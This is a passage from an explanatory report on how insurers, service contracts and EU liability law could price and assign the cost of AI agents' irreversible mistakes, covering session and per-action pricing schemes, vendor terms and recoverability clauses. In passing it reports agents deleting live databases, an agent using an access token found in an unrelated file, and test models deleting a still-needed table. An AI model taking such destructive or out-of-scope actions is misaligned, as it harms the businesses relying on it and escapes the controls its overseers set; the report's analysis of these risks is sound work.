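Trout and colleagues also cite fire insurance as a model, and it is a better precedent for pricing recovery than their list of questions. In the United States, the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their emergency communications, fire departments and water supplies. Property insurers charge less in communities with better scores. Fire departments mostly limit the damage from fires that have already started, so these insurers are pricing the ability to respond to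 a loss, much as an insurer of AI agents would if it priced the ability to undo an agent's actions.

Trout and colleagues imagine a comparable score for agents, which would combine up-to-date guardrails, robust monitoring, performance under stress tests and good governance. Monitoring would help the retailer notice an overwritten record sooner. But the score would not separately measure whether the retailer could then restore it, so two companies with the same guardrails and monitoring could get the same score even if only one had a working backup.

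## How have researchers proposed to price irreversible actions?

No insurer selling cover for agents publishes a price for the ability to undo an action, but researchers have proposed formulas for calculating one. Xu and colleagues price a whole working session from the trace it leaves. Hao-Hsuan Chen of Taiwan's National Chengchi University prices each action just before the agent takes it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* sets out Chen's mathematics, and *Insuring Every Action* reports the experiments. Nobody has yet compared either set of prices with paid claims.

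### Scoring a session by its worst actions

Xu and colleagues insure an "episode", which consists of one customer, one task and the agent's trace. They first score every action in the trace:

action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution

Uncertainty is how unsure the agent is about the action. Timing is where the action falls in the session, and attribution is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. The weights add up to 1 and vary with the kind of work. In finance, attribution counts for half, because so much depends on proving who was responsible. The paper suggests these starting values, among others:

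| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0 |
| Editing a file under version control | 0.10 |
| Inserting database records, with rollback | 0.20 |
| Deleting something that has a restore path | 0.70 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1.00 |

A deletion that someone can restore therefore scores much closer to a sent email than to a database insert with rollback. Xu and colleagues tell users to replace these defaults where backups or approval steps make an action easier to reverse. But they didn't derive the defaults from data on how often restoration works, so an insurer would have to choose its own score for a tested backup.

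In one worked example, a coding agent fixes a date-parsing fault and then runs a migration that rewrites records in a company's live database without a dry run. Eight of the agent's ten actions only read, test or check, so they score zero. The code edit scores 0.08. The migration scores 0.62, which is its irreversibility (0.90) multiplied by the sum of its other factors (0.69).

The session score is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the score of the worst actions:

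0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.29

An S-shaped curve converts 0.29 into a 22% chance of a claim. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is the expected loss plus a 5% loading, 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases ($18,327), and a $50 administration fee. The total for a session of ten actions is $12,324, or 42% of the amount at stake.

If the company could roll the migration back and the insurer lowered its irreversibility to 0.20, the session score would fall to 0.07, the chance of a claim to 7%, and the expected loss to about $2,000, a reduction of 68%. Better rollback could lower the expected loss only a little more, because the curve gives every session, even one that only reads, at least a 4.7% chance of a claim. To reduce it further, the insurer would also have to lower its estimate of how large the loss could be.

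The result also depends heavily on how many actions count as "the worst". The paper's general rule averages the worst fifth, which would be two of these ten actions, but the example uses only the migration. Averaging the migration with the code edit would cut the chance of a claim from 22% to 13%, below the 15% level that would have triggered the example's safeguard before the migration ran.

Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role, meaning one kind of task and fixed permissions. They prove that the more features a trace can have, the more past sessions an insurer needs before trace-based prices are reliably better than a flat price. An agent that only answers a retailer's customers soon builds up a history of similar sessions, but a general-purpose agent that both edits code and pays suppliers may never do so.

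### How accurate are the prices?

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated sessions. An insurer that charged one flat price for the product misjudged the expected loss by $17,700 on average. Basing the price on the customer, task and trace cut the average error to $569.

The simulation makes this easier than it would be in practice. It draws a hidden chance of failure for each session and multiplies it by a typical cost to get the "true" expected loss. It then generates the agent's actions from the same hidden chance, with some random noise. For instance, an action's irreversibility is roughly 0.8 times the chance of failure.

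In the simulation, agents that take irreversible actions are the most likely to fail. Real agents needn't follow that pattern. Most of what a payments agent does is hard to reverse, yet it may rarely make a mistake, while an agent that only summarises documents may misread many of them.

The same problem affects the evidence that irreversibility matters most. When the score used all five factors, its ranking of simulated sessions by risk had a correlation of 0.948 with the true ranking. Removing irreversibility lowered the correlation to 0.751, a far larger drop than removing any other factor caused. But irreversibility multiplies all the other factors in the score, and the simulation calculates it from the answer the score is meant to estimate. Removing it also reduced the pricing error by 40%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The test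 shows how the score works, but it doesn't measure how much irreversibility contributes to real losses.

The result was much weaker on real sessions. Xu and colleagues tested whether their method could tell failed tasks from successful ones in 5,000 recorded coding sessions. They measured the chance that a failed session gets a higher risk estimate than a successful one, which would be 50% for random guesses. The session score alone reached only 55%, their calibrated model reached 64%, and a neural network trained on the order of the agent's tool calls reached 68%. The calibration they describe only rescales the score, which can't change how sessions rank, so it is unclear where the improvement from 55% to 64% came from.

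Failing a coding task is also only a rough proxy for causing an insured loss. In customer service, the relationship between activity and failure can even reverse. Xu and colleagues found in a small test that an agent may fail because company policy stops it from acting, so the sessions that fail can be those with little activity. An insurer that applied the coding calibration to the retailer's agent might therefore charge more for its better sessions.

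An expert also checked the labels on 300 of the coding sessions and accepted 295 unchanged. The labels were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely. The expert also judged whether the reasoning behind each loss estimate held up, answering "yes" for 53.7% of the sessions and "partial" for the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't confirm the dollar amounts, which they based on public incidents and their own scenarios.

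### Who overpays, who leaves and whether the insurer survives

Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a session, and financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. When customers in the simulation could leave, the low-risk ones did, and the price rose towards the cost of insuring financial work.

The paper's average claim costs seem to account for this subsidy even without the traces. They are about $75,200 for a financial task, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work, and $300 for documents, for an overall average of about $19,900. If every customer paid that average, a document customer would overpay by $19,600 and a financial customer would underpay by $55,300.

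An insurer could remove most of this subsidy by asking what kind of work the agent does, without reading any traces or finding out whether anyone could undo the agent's actions. Insurers already ask about a customer's industry, so the flat price is a weak baseline. Comparing two customers who do the same work with different undo systems would be a more useful test of recoverability, but Xu and colleagues didn't do this.

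More accurate prices also didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent in every period. Xu and colleagues counted it as solvent in a period if its premiums covered claims and administration, without reinsurance or other outside capital. Premiums were sufficient in 23.8% of periods with a charge of 30 cents per dollar of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and in 79.8% with a charge of a full dollar. They also tested a formula with lower premiums, modelled on the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal that relies on escrow and collateral. Its premiums were sufficient in 1.7% of periods at the smaller charge and 4.5% at the larger one.

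Fewer potential buyers took the cover at the higher premiums. At 30 cents, 14.8% bought it, compared with 57.4% under the cheaper formula with the same trace information. These results also depend on invented losses.

### Reviewing risky actions

Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 recorded coding sessions to test whether the traces could help prevent losses. Better pricing left the average loss in the worst 5% of sessions unchanged, because a premium changes who pays for a loss but not whether it happens. The worst losses fell only when the simulated system reviewed or stopped risky actions.

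| Rule for stepping in | Share of sessions affected | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Step in at every deletion, database action or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow the recommendations of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Step in when the expected saving exceeds the cost of doing so | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last rule cut the worst losses by a calculated 72%, with the fewest interruptions, but nobody actually stopped these agents. The figure depends partly on the assumption that each review prevents a set share of the expected loss. If reviewers approve actions without reading them, the reduction will be smaller.

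Still, the costs strongly favour review in cases like the database migration. The paper assumes an engineer's review costs $80, compared with an expected loss of $6,453. The review would pay for itself if it prevented one-eightieth of that loss.

Review may also make some deployments insurable. When capital for bad years was expensive, review raised the share of simulated finance sessions worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5%. For recorded coding sessions, the share rose only from 83.6% to 83.9%, so the benefit may be much larger in finance than in coding.

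### Charging for each action

Chen's system sits between the agent and its tools. The agent can only propose an action, and the system decides whether to carry it out. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* defines a priced action as one that makes a change outside the agent that the agent can't reverse by itself, freely and immediately. The contract sets how much time and cost a reversal can involve and still count as free and immediate.

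Each priced action has a safe default, a less committing action that serves the same purpose. For sending an email, it is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice, it is preparing the payment for approval. The charge is the difference in risk:

charge = risk of taking the action − risk of taking the safe default

In a hypothetical example, sending an email carries a risk of $60, and saving a draft carries a risk of $5 because the customer has to wait for an answer. The charge for sending is the difference, $55. The contract fixes the safe default in advance so that the retailer can't later choose a risky alternative to lower the charge.

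In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen sorts actions into seven classes, which determine what the system does when the reserve can't cover the charge.

| Class | When it applies | What the system does if the reserve is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The action changes nothing | Carries it out, since there is no charge |
| Additive write | The action only adds data | Carries it out, since there is no charge |
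| Small payment | The amount is within a fixed cap | Carries it out, since there is no charge |
| Modifying write | The action changes or removes data that someone can restore | Shows the change without making it |
| Destructive | The action changes or removes data that nobody can restore | Logs the proposal |
| Large payment | The amount is above the cap | Drafts the payment for a person to approve |
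| External commitment | The action binds someone outside the system's control | Passes it to a person |

The system checks for an external commitment first, then for a payment, and then for changes to data. Three of the retailer's actions show how the rules work:

- **Overwriting a customer's address** is a modifying write if the system has kept the old address. If it hasn't, the same command is destructive.
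- **Refunding $300** is a large payment if the cap is $100. A $40 refund would go through without a charge, even to the wrong customer.
- **Emailing a customer** is an external commitment, whether or not the agent has chosen the right recipient.

Chen regards external commitments as the hardest to insure. An insurer can estimate the cost of a mistaken payment, but the retailer can't cancel another party's rights or make a recipient forget an email. Chen writes that no budget could include a price for reversing such a commitment without the other party's agreement.

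The experiments nevertheless price external commitments, and their price is not always the highest. In the refund simulation, the system began allowing external commitments at lower reserves than it required for large refunds. An action's class therefore determines who takes over when the reserve is too low, and a separate estimate determines the charge.

The boundaries between classes can also be unclear. *Insuring Every Action* lists booking a flight as a large payment in one place and as an external commitment in another. The difference matters because the two classes have different safe defaults. A large payment becomes a draft awaiting approval, while an external commitment pauses the agent until a person steps in.

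### Spending the reserve

Before each action, the system quotes a charge and sets that amount aside from a fixed reserve. It then checks whether anything relevant has changed since the quote, such as an employee editing the customer's record, and if so it has to quote again. With a reserve of $500 and a charge of $55 per email, the retailer's agent could send nine emails and would have to hand the tenth to a person.

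The reserve falls by the full charge even if all nine emails are correct, and the retailer doesn't get the money back. Chen logs the difference between charges and actual losses so an insurer could use it to set later prices. Until an insurer does so, a careful agent uses up its reserve as fast as a careless one that proposes the same actions.

If the estimates behind the charges are sound, the reserve guarantees that total losses stay within total charges with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Chen divides the remaining 5% chance of a shortfall equally among the actions, so with 100 actions, each charge must cover the loss in 99.95% of cases. An insurer would need many thousands of records of similar actions to check such a charge.

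The guarantee also covers only actions that pass through the system. The agent at PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file, and an agent that did the same could use the token to act outside the system and avoid any charge.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proves that an action has a positive price if it could cause a loss that no later step can fully repair. But allowing such an action raises the total capital needed only if it is riskier than everything the agent may already do. If the retailer's agent can already send out the whole customer list, permission to email one customer adds a charge but doesn't increase the worst possible loss. The retailer would save more capital by removing access to the list than by restricting individual emails.

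Chen doesn't claim that these charges make agents safer overall. An agent with no safer way to do its job might stop working, which can also cause losses.

### Four environments and three models

Chen tested the system in four environments and measured the reserve needed to let agents use half of their authority, where riskier actions generally count for more. The last column compares this reserve with the average reserve needed to allow every priced action.

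| Environment | Material | Reserve for half of the authority | As a share of the average full reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 | 56% |
| Online retail | 30 recorded sessions | 576 | 144% |
| Airline bookings | 30 recorded sessions | 1,014 | 98% |
| Databases | 360 replayed sessions | 6,457 | 67% |

The database environment needed 22 times as much as the refund environment. Chen argues that the order reflects how irreversible the most serious actions are, from capped refunds to deleting a database table. But the last column gives a different order, with databases second-lowest and retail highest. The 22-fold difference therefore seems to come largely from the size of the losses, especially the roughly 6,400 units the system charges for deleting a table. Irreversibility may explain part of that charge, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the value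 of the data.

The reserve's protection also dropped abruptly above a certain level, so a company that set its reserve slightly too high would lose most of that protection. In the database environment, agents with a reserve of 6,250 never carried out a destructive action, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, they did so in 53% of sessions, and the average loss rose to $947, about 88% of the loss with no controls. The airline results showed a similar jump when the reserve became large enough to cover bookings.

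The refund simulation gives the best evidence for the method, because it counted the cost of refusing legitimate refunds as well as paying bad ones. A fixed limit on each action let agents use 75% of their authority, with an average loss of $287. Chen's system, with a reserve of 700, let them use 77%, with an average loss of $147. The agents had about the same freedom in both cases, so the lower loss came from choosing better which actions to allow. However, the simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen wrote the rules that determined their losses.

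Chen also let three models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, propose actions on a live test database. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out old rows. With a reserve of 500, the system prevented the losses in all 30 runs, which was bound to happen because the harmful actions cost far more than 500. The results don't include how often the system would have blocked a deletion that the company wanted.

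When the reserve was large enough to allow deleting the table, both GPT models deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. After a refusal, GPT-5.4-mini made the most further proposals on the table task and the fewest on the row task, while GPT-4.1-mini did the reverse. Five runs per task are too few to rank the models, but the differences suggest that an insurer should ask which model a customer uses, even if the permissions are the same.

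### Sessions or single actions?

The two methods need different information at different times.

| | Pricing a session | Pricing each action |
|---|---|---|
| What has a price | One customer, one task and the whole trace | One proposed action |
| When the price is set | From past sessions, with possible updates during the current one | Just before the action |
| Who needs the data | The insurer, which needs past traces and the value of the customer's assets | The system running the agent, which needs to forecast losses with and without the action |
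| Partial recovery | A number from 0 to 1 for each type of action | Possible in the loss forecast, but the classes treat data as restorable or not |
| Late recovery | No measure of how long an error goes unnoticed | A limit in the contract on how long a free reversal may take |

Session pricing suits an insurer that wants to compare customers and charge a familiar kind of premium. It can also detect patterns across several actions, but the insurer would have to see detailed traces, which may contain the customer's private data. Xu and colleagues describe a price that could rise or fall as the agent works. In the database example, the risk estimate used to set the price rises almost fourfold when the migration runs. A customer could try to avoid the increase by stopping the session and starting a new one just before a risky step, so the researchers suggest a contract term that would keep the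 higher price.

Pricing each action before it happens gives the customer a reason to avoid a particular irreversible step. The insurer can also see less of the customer's data, because Chen's permanent log stores coded fingerprints of the proposals and actions. But the system needs a believable forecast of what would happen if the agent went ahead and if it didn't. For an email to a customer, that means estimating how often the address is wrong, what the message reveals and how the recipient will react before the email is sent.

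### Partial and late recovery

Most repairs recover only some of the loss. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) proposes charging for the loss likely to remain after recovery. In a simulation of agents that buy supplies, a company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, so a $15,000 purchase leaves an average loss of $3,750. The charge is $7,800 because it has to cover the remaining loss on 95% of purchases, including many that recover less than the average.

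If the company could show that it always recovered 75%, the charge would fall to $3,750, even though the average recovery hadn't improved. This pricing would reward a company for testing its recovery process and making the results more predictable. Unlike Chen's system, which keeps the charge, the system also returns it if someone cancels the action or successfully compensates for it, so the retailer would have a financial reason to catch a wrong email during its ten-minute hold. Mohammadi describes the main unsolved problem as setting charges that are cautious enough and allow for linked losses.

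These methods also need people to agree on what is recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi drafted five-level reversibility ratings for 536 agent tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI model. Of the 148 tools that Sufi rated, Sufi kept the draft rating for 75 and moved 67 to a less reversible level. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who would carry out the repair and whether outsiders might see the change. Two insurers could easily make different assumptions and charge different prices for the same tool.

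The right answer can also change after the agent has acted. Waghmare and Sufi found this problem in tests on both text files and databases. When they removed a table the agent had created, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but they had also erased a row that someone had later added to the table.

The retailer's overwritten address gets harder to repair as time passes, but neither method accounts for how late someone notices the mistake. Xu and colleagues' timing factor measures only when the action happened within the session, and Chen's class depends on whether the old address exists when the agent overwrites it. To charge correctly for late discovery, an insurer would also need to know how long such mistakes usually go unnoticed at that retailer.

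## How do service contracts divide the cost of an agent's mistake?

An insurer has to know which mistakes the retailer will pay for before it can price them. That depends mostly on the retailer's contracts with its software suppliers. Suppliers commonly promise to keep a service running, but they promise much less about repairing an agent's mistakes.

### What an uptime promise pays

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out databases through a service called RDS. Under the *Amazon RDS Service Level Agreement* (2024), AWS aims to keep a database it runs in several locations available for 99.95% of each month. If AWS falls short, the customer can claim a service credit worth a percentage of that month's bill for the database.

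| Availability in the month | Downtime in a 30-day month | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% or more | Up to 21.6 minutes | None |
| 99.0% to 99.95% | Up to 7.2 hours | 10% |
| 95.0% to 99.0% | Up to 36 hours | 25% |
| Below 95.0% | More than 36 hours | 100% |

Suppose the retailer pays $400 a month for its database and again loses $1,000 of profit for every hour its shop is closed. A ten-hour outage costs it $10,000 and earns a $100 credit. After 40 hours, it has lost $40,000 and can claim $400. The credit normally comes off future RDS bills. To get it, the retailer has to file a request within about two billing cycles and send logs of the errors. Unless the main contract provides otherwise, the credit is the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy".

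If the retailer's agent deletes the orders table by mistake, AWS owes no service credit. AWS counts a minute as downtime only when every attempt to connect to the running database fails, and the database still accepts connections without that table. If the agent deleted the whole database, nobody could connect, but the SLA excludes problems that result from the customer's "voluntary actions or inactions" or from the customer's software.

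The retailer can claim little else under the main contract. The customer agreement published by AWS (2026) makes customers responsible for all activity in their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Customers must also back up their own data. AWS excludes liability for lost profits, for indirect and consequential losses, and for the value of the customer's content. It caps its remaining liability at the fees paid for the service in the previous 12 months, which for the retailer is $4,800. The cap would rarely matter after a deletion, because the exclusions already rule out claims for most of the loss.

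AWS has a reasonable case for these terms, since it didn't choose the agent or give it permission to delete tables. The retailer could pay for AWS Backup, a separate service that stores copies, but the SLA for that service (AWS, 2022) is another monthly uptime target. The service could meet that target even if nobody had set it to copy the orders table.

### What agent vendors accept

A vendor that designs and runs the agent has more influence over its mistakes than a database host does, but its terms may be no more favorable to the customer. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, updated its standard terms in January and June 2026. The January version, *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), defined "output" as whatever the service generated and returned. The June version, *Master Services Agreement* (2026), adds "actions" to the definition. The customer must judge whether output is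 suitable before using it, and Cognition disclaims liability for the consequences if the customer accepts the output or fails to review it.

That duty is easier to meet for code than for actions. A programmer can read a suggested change before using it, but a deletion takes effect as soon as the agent runs it. To review the deletion first, the customer would have to make the agent wait for approval or work on a copy, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

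Under both versions, the customer is responsible for routine backups, and Cognition has no obligation or liability for the loss, corruption or recovery of the customer's data. The January terms also excluded damages for data recovery and capped other liability at 12 months' fees. However, a signed order form could override those terms, so a large customer could have negotiated a promise to restore data.

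Replit accepts more of the work. Under its published table of responsibilities, Replit backs up the code of published apps and the databases it manages, while users must review the agent's code and approve sensitive actions, such as publishing an app. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones after its agent deleted Lemkin's data, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

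But the table gives no deadline for a restore and no payment if one fails. Replit's terms of August 2026, excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, disclaim both direct and indirect damages as far as the law allows. A user whose backup was unusable could point to a duty Replit had accepted and still have no claim for money under those terms.

For customer service, the retailer might buy Fin, an agent from Intercom, which renamed itself Fin in May 2026 (*Intercom, Inc*). Fin can answer questions and update records in other systems. Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* (2025) counts Fin as available when it "can generate text responses to customer inquiries", so Fin would count as available even if it sent every answer to the wrong customer.

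It is unclear whether this SLA applies, because it names Fin but Intercom's *Terms & Policies* includes the sentence "No service level agreement with Intercom applies to an AI Product". Intercom also gives no warranties or indemnities for its AI products' output. Under its acceptable-use rules, customers must not rely on output without checking it independently, for instance by human review. A retailer that bought the agent to answer customers overnight probably has no staff available then to check its answers.

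### Fees and guarantees tied to outcomes

Some vendors charge for results, but this does not necessarily make them share the cost of mistakes. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk* lists a price of $0.99 for most outcomes and $9.99 for finding a sales prospect that meets the customer's criteria. Fin charges for at most one outcome per conversation, however many actions the agent takes. The most common outcome is presumably a "resolution", which means nobody asked for further help after Fin's last answer.

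Suppose a customer asks the retailer to change her address, and the agent instead changes the record of another customer with the same surname. She thanks the agent and leaves. The conversation meets the definition of a resolution, so the retailer owes $0.99. The fee would be the same if the agent had changed the right record or sent her details to a stranger.

Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* also offers a refund to dissatisfied new customers. They have to use Fin in at least 250 paid conversations and ask within 90 days of subscribing. Intercom refunds only what they spent on Fin, up to $1 million. At $0.99 each, 250 outcomes cost about $248. To reach the cap, a customer would need more than a million outcomes in 90 days, or about 11,200 a day.

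Intercom puts more of its own money at risk in a separate offer, *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee*, which promises $1 million to customers in a programme for high-volume users if Fin resolves less than 65% of their conversations. Fini (2024), a smaller vendor, offers new enterprise customers 90 free days if its agent misses performance benchmarks, one of which is resolving 90% of eligible queries. To qualify, customers must have at least a million support tickets a year and let the agent handle 100,000 interactions during the trial.

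These guarantees show that vendors will accept a financial penalty tied to a result they can measure. But the measure they chose, the resolution rate, could make irreversible mistakes more likely. An agent may lower its rate by passing a doubtful refund to a person and will probably raise it by paying at once, so a vendor close to the 65% threshold would have a reason to prefer an agent that pays.

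### How a recoverability clause could work

A contract could instead make payments depend on how well the vendor reverses mistakes. It would divide the agent's actions into classes, give each class an undo window, and set two targets that engineers already use for backups. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable time to restore a service. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent data the customer may lose, measured in time. If it is five minutes, the vendor has to save changes at least every five minutes.

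In this illustrative clause, the retailer pays its vendor $1,000 a month, and the vendor hosts the customer database.

| Action class | What the vendor promises | Undo window | Recovery time objective | Recovery point objective | Most the vendor pays in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to hosted records | Restore the old values and keep later genuine changes | 30 days | 4 hours | 5 minutes | $250,000 |
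| Outgoing emails | Hold each email and cancel it on request | 10 minutes | Immediate | Not applicable | $25,000 |
| Refunds and payments | Ask the recipient or the bank to return the money | 2 days | 5 working days | Not applicable | $12,000 |
| Actions nobody can undo | Get a person's approval first | None | None | Not applicable | $12,000 |

The $12,000 caps equal a year's fees, as caps do in ordinary service contracts. The vendor accepts a cap about 20 times higher for hosted records because it can control whether the repair works. It might also accept a higher cap for payments if a third party held the money until the undo window closed.

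When the vendor misses a promise, it pays 80% of the remaining documented loss, up to the cap for that class. Unlike an AWS credit, this payment rises with the harm. The retailer bears the other 20%, so it still has a reason to limit the damage. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar distinction for insurance policies. They would give ordinary cover to database changes, which an insurer can verify well from the logs. For claims about a model's output that the insurer can only partly verify, they might set a lower limit and require the policyholder to share the loss.

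Suppose the agent overwrites 500 customer records on a Monday, and the retailer reports it on Thursday. Correcting the records by hand would cost $80 each, including calls to customers, for a total of $40,000.

| Vendor's result within four hours | Remaining loss | Vendor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores all 500 records | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Restores 450 records | $4,000 | $3,200 | $800 |
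| Restores none | $40,000 | $32,000 | $8,000 |

If the vendor's terms excluded data loss and recovery, as Cognition's do, the vendor would pay nothing in any of these cases. Under the illustrative clause, it would also pay nothing if the retailer reported the error on day 31. The parties could start the undo window when the retailer discovers an error, but then the vendor would have to keep every old version indefinitely.

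A misdirected email that causes $40,000 of harm falls under the last class once the ten-minute hold has ended. If an employee approved the email, the vendor has kept its promise and owes nothing. If the agent sent it without asking, the vendor would owe 80% of the loss, or $32,000, but the cap reduces the payment to $12,000. The retailer would still need insurance for most of that loss.

The clause also needs a test, because a vendor can't wait for disasters to prove that restoration works. The parties could agree that each quarter the vendor will damage a random sample of records in a copy of the live database, let other changes accumulate, and then try to restore the sample without losing those changes. The sample has to be large enough that a vendor is unlikely to pass by luck. A vendor whose restorations work 90% of the time has a 39% chance of meeting a 95% target in a test of 20 records,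 but only a 6% chance in a test of 100.

In the earlier example, the retailer's agent made four errors a year that could be undone, each costing $40,000 if nobody reversed it. If the retailer's staff notice 95% of them in time and 95% of restorations work, an average of 0.19 restorations a year will fail. At $32,000 per failure, the promise would cost the vendor about $6,100 a year, or half of its annual fee. A vendor that charged about a dollar per task could not absorb this, so it would have to raise the price or make restorations more reliable. If 99% of them worked, the cost would fall to about $1,200.

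Errors that the staff notice too late cost another $8,000 a year, all of which the retailer pays. The clause therefore puts most of the cost of failed repairs on the vendor, which can improve them, and leaves the cost of slow detection with the retailer, whose staff have to notice the errors. If the retailer also has insurance, its insurer should account for the vendor's payments when setting the premium, or the retailer would pay twice for the same protection.

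### Liability that a contract can't remove

Vendors can't disclaim all liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and the developer as the manufacturer. The rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. Older products stay under the previous directive.

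The new rules give people a right to compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, including the cost of recovering it. Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. If a defect causes a consumer's agent to delete ten years of family photographs, and a specialist charges €900 to recover them, the vendor can't use a liability cap in its terms to avoid paying that bill.

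Under Recital 20, part of the Directive's explanatory introduction, destroyed data doesn't automatically cause a material loss if the victim can retrieve it at no cost, for instance from a backup, or if a business restores it. A vendor that keeps deleted photographs for 30 days and restores them free might therefore owe little or nothing, while one that keeps no copies might owe the full €900. The Directive doesn't mention undo windows or restore tests, but it gives vendors of consumer agents a financial reason to offer them.

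The Directive wouldn't help the retailer, because only natural persons can claim and the overwritten customer record is professional data. Data used for professional purposes is excluded even if the owner also uses it privately. A freelancer whose agent wiped a laptop could claim for private photographs but not for invoices. The customer whose address went to a stranger can't rely on the Directive either, because it covers data destruction but leaves data leaks to data-protection law.

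Consumers also have to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts will have to decide when an agent's mistake meets that test. The Directive makes a defect easier to prove in some cases. If the consumer shows that an "obvious malfunction" during ordinary use caused the damage, the court must presume a defect, though the vendor can rebut this. Once the consumer presents a plausible claim, the court can also order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's trace. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court must again presume a defect.

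A vendor might argue that the consumer should have kept a backup. Courts may reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, and the Directive's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The Directive doesn't specify whether failing to keep a backup is comparable. A vendor that wrote a backup duty into its terms could not use the clause to limit its liability, but it might cite the clause as evidence that it had warned the consumer.

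The cost also may not reach the company that built the agent. If a phone maker includes a small software firm's agent in its phones, a consumer harmed by the agent can claim from either company. But the phone maker may agree in advance not to recover its payments from the small firm. The Directive permits such agreements in order to encourage innovation, but they would weaken the small firm's incentive to make its agent's actions easier to undo.

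Some standard terms already allow for such laws. AWS's liability cap doesn't apply where the law forbids a limit, and AWS added references to legal limits to that section in September 2025, according to its *Recent Changes*. These laws may matter more for Replit. Its standard terms are for personal, non-commercial use, according to ConductAtlas, so they cover many of the people the Directive is meant to protect.

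### Who controls the backups?

Business customers can get a recoverability clause only if the vendor agrees to it, and vendors have reason to refuse. Customers usually decide where their data is stored, what the agent can reach and how long backups last. A vendor such as Cognition can't restore a database it doesn't host. If it promised to, it would be insuring customers against their own poor backups, and those with the worst backups would benefit most.

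One answer is to give each party duties only for the systems it controls. Replit's table already works this way. Replit maintains the tools that it supplies, and users are responsible for any they connect themselves. It backs up the databases it manages, while users handle incidents that begin in their own apps. The retailer's contract could follow the same pattern:

- **The vendor** restores records in databases it hosts. For other systems, it saves the old value before each change, holds outgoing emails, and refuses to delete data unless it can confirm that a recent backup exists elsewhere.
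- **The retailer** keeps backups of the systems it runs, limits what the agent can reach, and reports errors within the undo window.
- **The hosting company**, under its own contract, keeps deleted volumes for a stated period and restores them by a stated deadline.

At PocketOS, this division would have mattered most for the hosting company, Railway. If Railway had promised a deadline for restoring data, Crane would have known whether to wait for the deleted database or start rebuilding, even if Railway owed little for missing the deadline. The agent's supplier could not have restored the volume, but it could have promised that the agent would ask before deleting one.

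Splitting the duties doesn't remove every dispute. Railway's safety copies protected deleted volumes but not tables deleted within a volume, so a contract would have to say who covers such damage. Restoration also requires judgement the vendor may lack. Replit leaves users to repair their own apps because "you're the only one who knows what “fixed” means in your context". The retailer's vendor can restore a customer's old address, but perhaps only the retailer knows whether the customer has moved since.

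The objection is strong against a vendor promising to undo everything, but much weaker against a promise limited to data the vendor hosts. Replit's acceptance of backup duties shows that a vendor will take on that work, and Intercom's $1 million offer shows that a vendor will pay for missing a measurable target. None of the AWS, Cognition, Replit or Intercom terms described here requires the vendor to pay the customer when a promised restoration fails. A small vendor might also be unable to pay a $250,000 claim, and its promise would then be worth little unless an insurer backed it.

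## Can money be held back until an action is known to be sound?

The parties can delay a payment or set money aside before the agent acts, so that they don't have to rely on a small vendor's ability to pay. Suppose the retailer's agent is about to pay a supplier's $5,000 invoice. The retailer's bank could wait until the next morning to send the payment, which leaves a night to cancel it. An escrow service could hold the $5,000 until the goods arrive. Or the agent's vendor could post collateral, a deposit it forfeits if the payment was wrong and the supplier won't return the money.

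A delay or an escrow keeps the payment itself recoverable. With collateral, the $5,000 is gone and the retailer receives money from the vendor's deposit instead. Only a delay would have stopped the misdirected email, since a deposit could at most have compensated the customer. A deposit goes back to its owner if nothing goes wrong, unlike the charges Chen's system deducts for each action.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

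The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) combines escrow, collateral and insurance in one set of open-source rules. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can make an agent's failures rarer but can't rule them out, so customers also need to know who will pay for them.

ARS deals with one job at a time. A requestor (a person or their AI assistant) hires a "business agent" to do the job. An evaluator judges the result, and an underwriter may insure the money at risk. The requestor and the business agent first sign an agreement that sets the task, the fee, the deadlines and the test of success. Every later step must include a code computed from that agreement, so neither side can change the terms unnoticed.

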